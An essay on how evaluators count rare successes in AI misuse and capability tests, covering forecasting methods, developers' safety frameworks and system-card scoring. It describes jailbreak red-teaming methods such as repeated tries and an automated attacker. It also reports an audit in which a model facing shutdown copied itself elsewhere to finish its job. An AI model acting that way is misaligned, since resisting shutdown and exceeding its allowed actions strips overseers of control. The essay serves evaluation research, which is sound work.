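A prompt that has never worked may still have a measurable chance of working, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call its elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to use this probability to predict, from a few hundred prompts that mostly fail, how dangerous the most successful of 100,000 similar prompts would be.

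They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny values. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that for many distributions the top of the range follows a straight line,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to rarer prompts.

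For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 works one time in a million (10^−6) and the best in 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line means it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The best prompt in 10,000 should then work about 0.2% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how successful the best prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence of instructions, because they could calculate this directly instead of sampling millions of answers. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of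 the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most successful prompt would work more than half the time.

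The method has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. A forecast based on ten scores can vary a lot from sample to sample. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the samples, and both used prompts from the same source. The prompts of a criminal who studies each refusal and rewrites his request come from a different source. The method also needs elicitation probabilities above zero. Nobody can directly calculate the probability that a model will complete a break-in over hundreds of commands, so it has to be estimated from sampled attempts, and if they all fail, there are no scores to fit a line to.

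Importance sampling can sometimes supply the missing probabilities. An evaluator samples from a modified model that produces the rare output more often, then corrects for the modification. If the modified model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each such answer is 5,000 times less probable under the original model, the original gives one about once in 10,000 attempts. (Højmark and colleagues describe the expert method as importance sampling with the wrong correction.)

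Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adjusted models' internal signals to make modified versions that refused less. They could then estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 failures in ordinary sampling could not rule out a rate of 0.6%. Innocent rewordings of a request could change these rates by several orders of magnitude. Like Jones and colleagues, they also used extreme value theory to extend their estimates to unseen requests.

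Researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always took the most probable token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. A program judged the answers, and it only had to misjudge one of the 10,000 as harmful for a request to count, so the 74% is weak evidence unless someone checks the answers. Importance sampling, which estimates how often a model does something rare by sampling from a version adjusted to do it more often, may suit refusals better than skills. Researchers know how to make a model refuse less, but not how to make it break into servers more often in the same way as the original.

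Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more basic problem with extrapolation. They took real user messages marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The extrapolated forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 63 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error.

According to one analysis, chance errors in a line fitted to only ten scores tend to make forecasts too high. But a forecast can be far too low if the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt that does much better than the rest. If one prompt in 100 million gets a model to comply, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, but ten billion real requests will include about 100. A better forecasting formula can't help when scores on common prompts carry little information about the rare kind. Schwarzer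 and Niekum instead train the model so that its worst cases follow the line. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to judge a model as it is.

### Attempts that end too early

Evaluators stop each attempt when it reaches a limit on messages, tokens, time or money. Højmark and colleagues, for example, counted any run that reached 30 messages without an answer as a failure. Such a run shows only that the model didn't finish within the limit, so the 3/n bound applies only to success within it.

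A run of failures can be misleading if the attempts were cut short. No model could finish AISI's simulated network attack on fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at five million could record 1,000 failures and correctly conclude that such attempts succeed less than 0.3% of the time. But those failures would be no evidence about longer attempts, some of which do succeed.

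The 3B result has the same weakness, because an evaluator can spend 3B on attempts that are all too short to work. Long attempts avoid this, but the same money buys fewer of them. For example, $30,000 buys 30,000 attempts at $1 each or 30 at $1,000. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which length is cheapest for an attacker, so they may have to spend 3B at each of several lengths. A cheaper first step is to save the state of runs that hit the limit and continue a sample of them with twice the budget. If those runs make no further progress, the limit probably wasn't the reason they failed.

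METR (2024) recommends a similar approach to failures in general. The evaluator does some basic elicitation, then separates the remaining failures that more work would probably fix from the rest. Suppose 60 of the 100 failed break-ins ended in the same typing error, 25 hit the cutoff, and 15 ended after the model had tried several methods without success. Only those 15 are good evidence about what the model would do with better instructions and more time. If the other 85 attempts, once fixed, would have succeeded at about the same rate as those 15, the upper bound on the success rate is about 18% rather than 3%.

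"Not solved" hides all of this, and an evaluator could report much more in a few lines. For the server, the entry might be:

- no success in 300 attempts, 60 under each of five wordings;
- total spending of $2,400, so a success probably costs more than $800 with these tools and at these prices;
- 45 attempts stopped at the limit of 200 steps, and 12 of them had already obtained a valid password;
- no attempt continued beyond the limit.

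A reader who expects criminals to pay a tenth as much can divide the $800 by ten. The 300 failures put an upper bound of about 1% on the average success rate across the five wordings, but only about 5% on the rate for any one wording. The 12 attempts with a valid password matter most, because the evaluator stopped them after they had passed what may be the hardest step, and a thief would have let them continue.

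## How developers, evaluators and regulators count intermittent success

Even with a careful record of attempts, costs and cutoffs, someone has to decide how much a rare success counts towards crossing a capability threshold. Usually the developer decides, using a safety framework that it wrote itself. Most of these frameworks leave the question open, so the decision depends a lot on how persuasive the people applying them find the case for counting rare successes.

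### The case for counting a rare success

One reason to count intermittent success is that a model that has put together the many parts of a working attack even once must have the knowledge to do so. Irregular takes this view of hacking tasks, and thinks evaluators should treat a task as "practically solved" when a model has a small chance of success at a manageable cost. A rise from 0% to 1% then matters a great deal, although it would hardly show on a chart of success rates.

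A single success in many attempts may reflect luck or lenient scoring. Luck is unlikely to explain a break-in, and lenient scoring is the more common problem. Chouldechova and colleagues read through the 160 "harmful" requests in a published jailbreaking study, one of which asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Yet the study counted an answer to any of them as a successful attack. An evaluator with one success in 100 attempts can guard against lenient scoring by reading that attempt closely.

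People who count rare successes also expect the success rate to rise as users find better prompts and attempts get cheaper. The Firefox experiment, in which working attacks went from two to 181 in one model generation, supports this expectation. But a higher rate at one step may not be enough if the harm requires every step to work. Evaluators often test routine steps, such as setting up a server, that an AI system would have to complete in sequence to cause harm on its own. A long sequence of such steps will nearly always fail even if each one works half the time, unless the system can notice a failed step and repeat it. The expected rise in success rates is therefore more concerning when the test covers the whole harmful act.

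Finally, missing a dangerous model may cost far more than a false alarm. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous model goes out without safeguards, and C the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are worth adding when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C, which means when

q > C / (C + L).

If a missed danger is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, a 1% chance that the model is dangerous is enough.

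This argument is sound, but C is easy to underestimate. Safeguards that stop a thief can also stop a company's security staff from testing their own server. False alarms also make later warnings less credible. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, one of them dangerous, and a rule flags the dangerous one and half of the rest. Only about one warning in ten will be right, and people may have stopped paying attention by the time the correct one comes.

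A rule that counts any success is also noisy. If two teams each make 100 attempts with a model that succeeds 1% of the time, there is a 46% chance that only one of them will see a success. A developer who disliked the first result could run the test again. A rule based on the average rate is steadier, but it treats a rise from 0% to 10% as no more important than a rise from 70% to 80%, which seems wrong for most kinds of misuse.

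### What the published rules specify

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) is a set of public commitments about catastrophic risks, which it defines as large-scale devastation that an AI model causes directly and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". The definition therefore depends on uplift, which a pass rate alone doesn't measure.

Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 set a pass rate for a test of whether the model could replicate itself and adapt without human help. As quoted in IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies, a model would reach the boundary for the stricter safety level by passing at least half of a set of tasks "with at least 10% pass rate (i.e. succeeding at one in ten attempts)".

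This rule counts intermittent success only if it is spread across many tasks. A model that solves five of ten tasks 10% of the time, and never solves the others, reaches the boundary even though its average success rate is 5%. A model that always solves four of the tasks but never the other six stays below the boundary, with an average of 40%.

The result can also depend heavily on chance. Suppose the evaluator makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks and counts a task as passed if any attempt succeeds. A model exactly at the boundary, with a 10% success rate on five tasks and zero on the others, has only a 12% chance of passing all five. A model with a 5% success rate on all ten tasks has about a 37% chance of passing five or more, although it doesn't reach the required rate on any of them.

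Anyone can check Anthropic's boundary, but, as IAPS points out, it is difficult to say how much danger to society it represents. IAPS prefers thresholds that state an added risk, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that wouldn't have happened without AI. Such thresholds are closer to what people care about but much harder to measure, because they require estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would try. Experts' estimates of such quantities varied widely in the exercise by Murray and colleagues.

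Later versions of Anthropic's policy define dangerous abilities mostly by whom a model could help. The October 2024 version set a threshold at a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The threshold leaves open how often the help has to work.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. Older versions tied each capability level to safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. The third version relies more on published risk reports, in which Anthropic argues how dangerous a model is overall. The introduction to the July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) says the aim is to ensure that the benefits of Anthropic's models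 "exceed their costs". A 1% success rate can be evidence in a risk report, but it doesn't trigger anything automatically, and large enough benefits could outweigh the risk it indicates.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is one way to qualify. This wording could include or exclude the hypothetical model that breaks into a server once in 100 attempts. An attack that costs 100 dollars and needs no human work is easy to scale, even if it usually fails. But few businesses would call a process automated if it failed 99% of the time. For biological threats, OpenAI specifies an actor by asking whether the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", but it doesn't say how many of the novices have to succeed.

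Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first critical level for hacking if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". As in the risk models by Murray and colleagues, a low success rate reduces the expected harm in proportion, but more attempts can make up for it.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework instead looked for reductions in the cost of an attack "of an order of magnitude or more". Suppose a professional would charge 5,000 dollars for a break-in, and a model succeeds 1% of the time. At a dollar an attempt, a successful break-in costs 100 dollars on average, a fiftyfold reduction that easily meets the threshold. At 40 dollars an attempt, it costs 4,000 dollars, a reduction of only a fifth, which falls far short. Of the rules discussed here, this one is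 the easiest to connect to expected cost per success, although Google DeepMind didn't prescribe that measure.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks them to match the elicitation that realistic misuse actors could carry out. For many crimes, a realistic misuse actor could make 500 attempts, so an evaluator who makes one attempt per task would struggle to meet that standard. The code doesn't specify a number of attempts, and developers define their own risk tiers.

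| Rule | Success rate | Attempts | Cost | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's autonomy test for Claude 3 (2024) | At least 10% on half the tasks | One success in ten | Not specified | None, since the model acts alone |
| Anthropic's policy (October 2024) | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | People with basic technical backgrounds |
| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Judgement, argued in risk reports | Judgement | Judgement | Depends on the type of harm |
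| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Novices for biological threats |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Judgement, through expected harm | Judgement | Judgement | Low- to moderately resourced actors for biological threats |
| EU code (2025) | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Misuse actors in the developer's own scenarios |

Leaving these numbers to judgement has some advantages, because a fixed pass rate suits some threats and not others, and it goes out of date when prices fall. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer applied a vague rule strictly, and the developer has a commercial interest in the outcome.

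### How system cards score success

Developers publish their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. The frameworks rarely specify how to score an intermittent success, so developers choose a method for each test.

In its late-2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, for a set of hacking competition exercises. For a test on weaknesses in web applications, it reported the success rate on a single attempt, reasoning that consistency affects the cost of an attack and the chance of staying unnoticed. This distinction is sensible because someone practising on a copy of a system can use the best of many attempts, while someone scanning live websites may not be able to.

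Irregular points out that most system cards include little or no information about cost, and cites two exceptions. OpenAI reported the average cost per success for GPT-5.2 on Irregular's challenges. Anthropic reported the average cost per attempt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym, a test in which a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software. Anthropic also reported that the model reproduced 28.9% of the flaws when it could spend at most two dollars on each, and 66.7% with 30 attempts at each, which cost about 45 dollars per flaw. A reader who saw only the lower figure would underestimate what the model can do on a fairly modest budget, but the higher figure is a poor guide to how it performs on a typical attempt.

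The results of a single test can be interpreted in even more ways. The *BEAM Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes Reflection AI's tests of Beam, the company's first model with public weights. In one test, Beam had to divide a DNA sequence into shorter pieces that someone could order and reassemble. It had three attempts at each of ten sequences. Beam succeeded 23 times, failed four times, refused once and ran out of time twice.

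| How to count | Beam's score |
|---|---|
| All 30 attempts, with time-outs as failures | 77% |
| The 28 attempts that finished | 82% |
| The 27 that finished without a refusal | 85% |
| Sequences solved at least once in three attempts | 100% |
| Sequences solved on all three attempts | 30% to 60% |

Reflection reports the 82% and the 100%. The last row follows from the other figures. Beam had seven failed attempts, with at most two on any one sequence, so between four and seven sequences had at least one failure.

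Beam ranked eleventh out of 13 models by success rate on finished attempts, but tied with ten others at 100% on the best-of-three score, which counts sequences solved at least once. The best-of-three score therefore shows that nearly all these models can do this task, but not which is better. It is the more useful score for judging misuse at this stage, because a program can check most of a design automatically and discard the bad ones. It is much less informative about the later laboratory work, where checks are slow. Reflection points out that passing the program's checks doesn't show that a supplier would accept the order or that the pieces would fit together.

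On a related test, which asked models to disguise a sequence from screening software, the choice changes the ranking the other way. Beam's average score was 27.9%, again eleventh of 13, but the average of its best scores on each sequence was 51.6%, which put it fifth. Reflection concludes that Beam could produce relatively strong solutions but did so inconsistently. That is a fair reading, but the scores are marks out of 100% from a jury of AI models, so 51.6% doesn't mean that half the attempts would have worked. Also, the best of three scores is always at least as high as their average, even if the variation comes entirely from the jury. If the marks follow a bell curve, the best of three is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the average.

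### How often an attack works, and whether any does

Reflection also hired the security company Gray Swan to test how easily Beam could be persuaded to help with harmful requests. Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade, which sent up to 200 messages for each scenario and changed its approach as it went. A grader scored each message as an attempt.

The *BEAM Model Technical Report* gives two results for each kind of harm. The attack success rate is the share of individual attempts that produced a harmful response, and the break rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. Reflection explains that Shade deliberately tries many unproductive approaches, so the attack success rate measures how often an attack works, not whether the model can be broken at all. Attempts rarely succeeded in any area. Shade got a harmful response in fewer than half of the biology and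 chemistry scenarios, but in most of the scenarios for hacking, persuasion and the other areas.

Both findings can easily be true. If each of 200 attempts at a scenario had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the attacker would break 63% of scenarios. A headline could sound reassuring or alarming depending on which number it used.

The break rate matters more when someone wants one harmful answer and has an automated attacker. It depends on the test as well as the model. With a limit of 2,000 messages, the attacker would break at least as many scenarios, and the rate would have been lower if Gray Swan had demanded more complete answers. A biology answer needed 13 of 18 points to count. The attack success rate is also useful because it affects how long an attacker has to keep going and how many chances the developer has to notice.

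Averages can hide the same concentration in tests of a model's behaviour. Reflection ran simulated audits to see whether Beam would weaken human control over it if given the opportunity. Across three scenarios about staying active without permission, Beam committed a clear violation in 30% of the audits. All the violations came from one scenario, in which Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job and began to copy itself elsewhere so that the copy could finish. If each scenario had about the same number of audits, Beam did this in around nine in ten audits of that scenario.

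A low rate in these audits is also hard to interpret. In the transcripts Reflection read, several other models scored zero on that scenario because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt the job. Those models might behave differently once they are capable enough to notice.

### When two rates can be compared

Companies often use success rates to claim that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for such a comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

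They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Nobody would compare the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on the old one. Researchers make the same mistake when they compare a best-of-392 rate with a single-try rate, as in the jailbreaking study with success rates of 89% and 31%. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the two rates would still measure different things.

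Unequal numbers of tries can distort comparisons between a jailbreak and the plain request. In a study of 17 jailbreaks, each method was tried about 50 times per request, but the plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each plain request 50 times on Llama 2 7B, at a very high temperature, and got a harmful answer at least once for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%. The two results used different graders, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreak's apparent success came from repeated tries.

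In the same researchers' test of 100 harmful requests, with 49 samples of each, the success rate on a single try stayed at about 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success rate for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes cancelled out in the average but not over 49 tries, because even a small chance of success adds up. Two temperature settings that look equally safe after one try can therefore carry quite different risks when someone keeps trying.

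The second condition can fail even when evaluators use the same grader for everything. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly approves. The measured rate will on average be

t × α + f × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. For one model, the grader recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. For the other, it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The models seem to differ in safety only because the grader makes different mistakes on each.

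By these standards, Reflection's comparison of 13 models on disguising DNA sequences is mostly coherent, since each model had three tries at the same ten sequences. Its validity is more doubtful. The three models on the jury were also among the 13 compared, so they were scoring their own outputs, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own outputs. Reflection also left attempts that timed out or failed to run out of the scores, which could inflate the results of a model that tends to get stuck.

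Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators state exactly what counts as success, which goals they are sampling from, and what the attacker can do. They found that many published studies don't explain how they calculated their success rates, and that readers usually can't correct comparisons between those rates afterwards unless the researchers kept detailed logs. Similarly, most of the frameworks describe the actor or the harm but not how to turn repeated attempts into one number.

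### The attempts that Anthropic left out

When Anthropic published the second version of its policy in October 2024, it admitted that some of its earlier evaluations had left out "basic elicitation techniques" such as best-of-N (making N attempts and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step before it answers). It believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

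In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong discussion, an employee on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied to a critic who didn't believe the company's statement. He wrote that "there was significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low even with better elicitation.

This defence is reasonable in principle, since a model far below the limit doesn't need to be measured precisely. But without repeated attempts, it is hard to know how far below the limit a model is. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of solving each of ten tasks. With one attempt at each, it will most likely solve none and appear far below the limit. With ten attempts at each, it will solve two or three on average, and has about a 9% chance of solving at least five. It would probably still be judged safe, but it would no longer look far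 below the limit. If Anthropic's staff saw models fail at the first step of every task, they had better grounds for confidence than the number of solved tasks alone.

Ten attempts cost ten times as much as one, but on most tests that is still a trivial sum for a large developer. A company that skips the extra attempts on a short test saves very little money and gets a much less informative result.

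### Safety buffers

A safety buffer is the gap between the capability level at which a developer acts and the level it considers dangerous. It allows for capabilities the tests missed and for improvements in the model before the next test. The EU code calls this a safety margin and tells developers to account for under-elicitation when they set it.

Irregular recommends a buffer for costs, because attackers may have better software or prompts than the evaluator. Suppose a developer decides that break-ins costing less than 1,000 dollars would be dangerous. It thinks criminals might succeed five times as often as its own testers, and prices might fall fourfold before the next round of tests. It should then act when a break-in costs its testers less than 20,000 dollars. Larger buffers also make testing more expensive. To rule out a cost of 20,000 dollars, the developer would have to spend about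 60,000 dollars on attempts without a single success.

Scoring a model by its best result over many attempts also acts as a buffer. If a model solves a task once in ten attempts, its successor may well solve it nearly every time, so a best-of-ten score gives early warning of what the next model will do on a typical attempt. But a developer that scores by best-of-ten and then adds a large margin for retries has counted the retries twice.

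The size of a buffer should depend on how often the developer tests. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Anthropic's October 2024 policy provided for a full assessment after six months or a fourfold increase. The critic on LessWrong complained that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether one was due.

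Six months now looks like a long time between tests. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026 and named its first Critical model, the next level up, on 1 September. A developer that tested just after the first date and again six months later would have needed a buffer nearly as wide as the gap between the two levels.

### Acting without proof

OpenAI's first High designation was a precaution. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it didn't have definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it couldn't rule this out and so applied the safeguards for that level. In August it said that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model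 Astra* (2026). Less than a month later, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level.

A precautionary designation suits intermittent success well. An evaluator who has seen a model complete an attack twice in 100 attempts can't say that it lacks the ability or that it is dependable, and a precautionary designation doesn't require either claim. It also lets the developer apply safeguards without a long wait for conclusive tests. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra, but that doesn't show that it was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a weaker model.

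Whether a developer "cannot rule out" a capability depends on its tests as much as on the model. After ten failures, a success rate of 26% is still possible, while after 3,000 failures only rates below about 0.1% are. A developer could use the phrase in either case, so it means little to outsiders unless the developer also publishes the number of attempts and the money spent.

What a developer does when the evidence is poor also matters. If it applies safeguards until it can rule out a danger, it has a reason to test thoroughly, because skimping on tests brings more restrictions. If it waits for clear evidence of danger before applying them, skimping makes release easier.

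Reflection's framework is closer to the second approach. It rates a model as Limited if the model causes no material change compared with similar models that anyone can already download. Reflection gave Beam this rating for all of its risks. The evidence included a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another model with public weights. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

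The *BEAM Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the sample was small and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, but its conclusion is still stronger than the data allow. The trial had no group without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift from either model. One user in ten scored high, which someone worried about rare success would want to investigate. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The user may have known more than the others, or may have found a way of asking that anyone could copy.

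Other evidence on Beam is more reassuring. When Irregular tested it on hacking, its average success rate on single tasks ranged from 43% to 60% across categories, but it completed none of the longer scenarios. Irregular judged that Beam didn't materially change the threat. Beam could still succeed at longer scenarios on rare occasions. If a scenario needed five steps and each worked half the time, Beam would complete it about 3% of the time, and ten such scenarios, tried once each, would all fail about 73% of the time.

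Reflection's comparison with existing models is a serious argument, because withholding Beam would achieve little if people can already download an equally dangerous model. But once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't add safeguards to the copies people have downloaded, whereas OpenAI can add them to a model on its own servers. A mistake is therefore harder to correct, which raises the loss L in the calculation above and lowers the probability of danger at which precaution is worthwhile.
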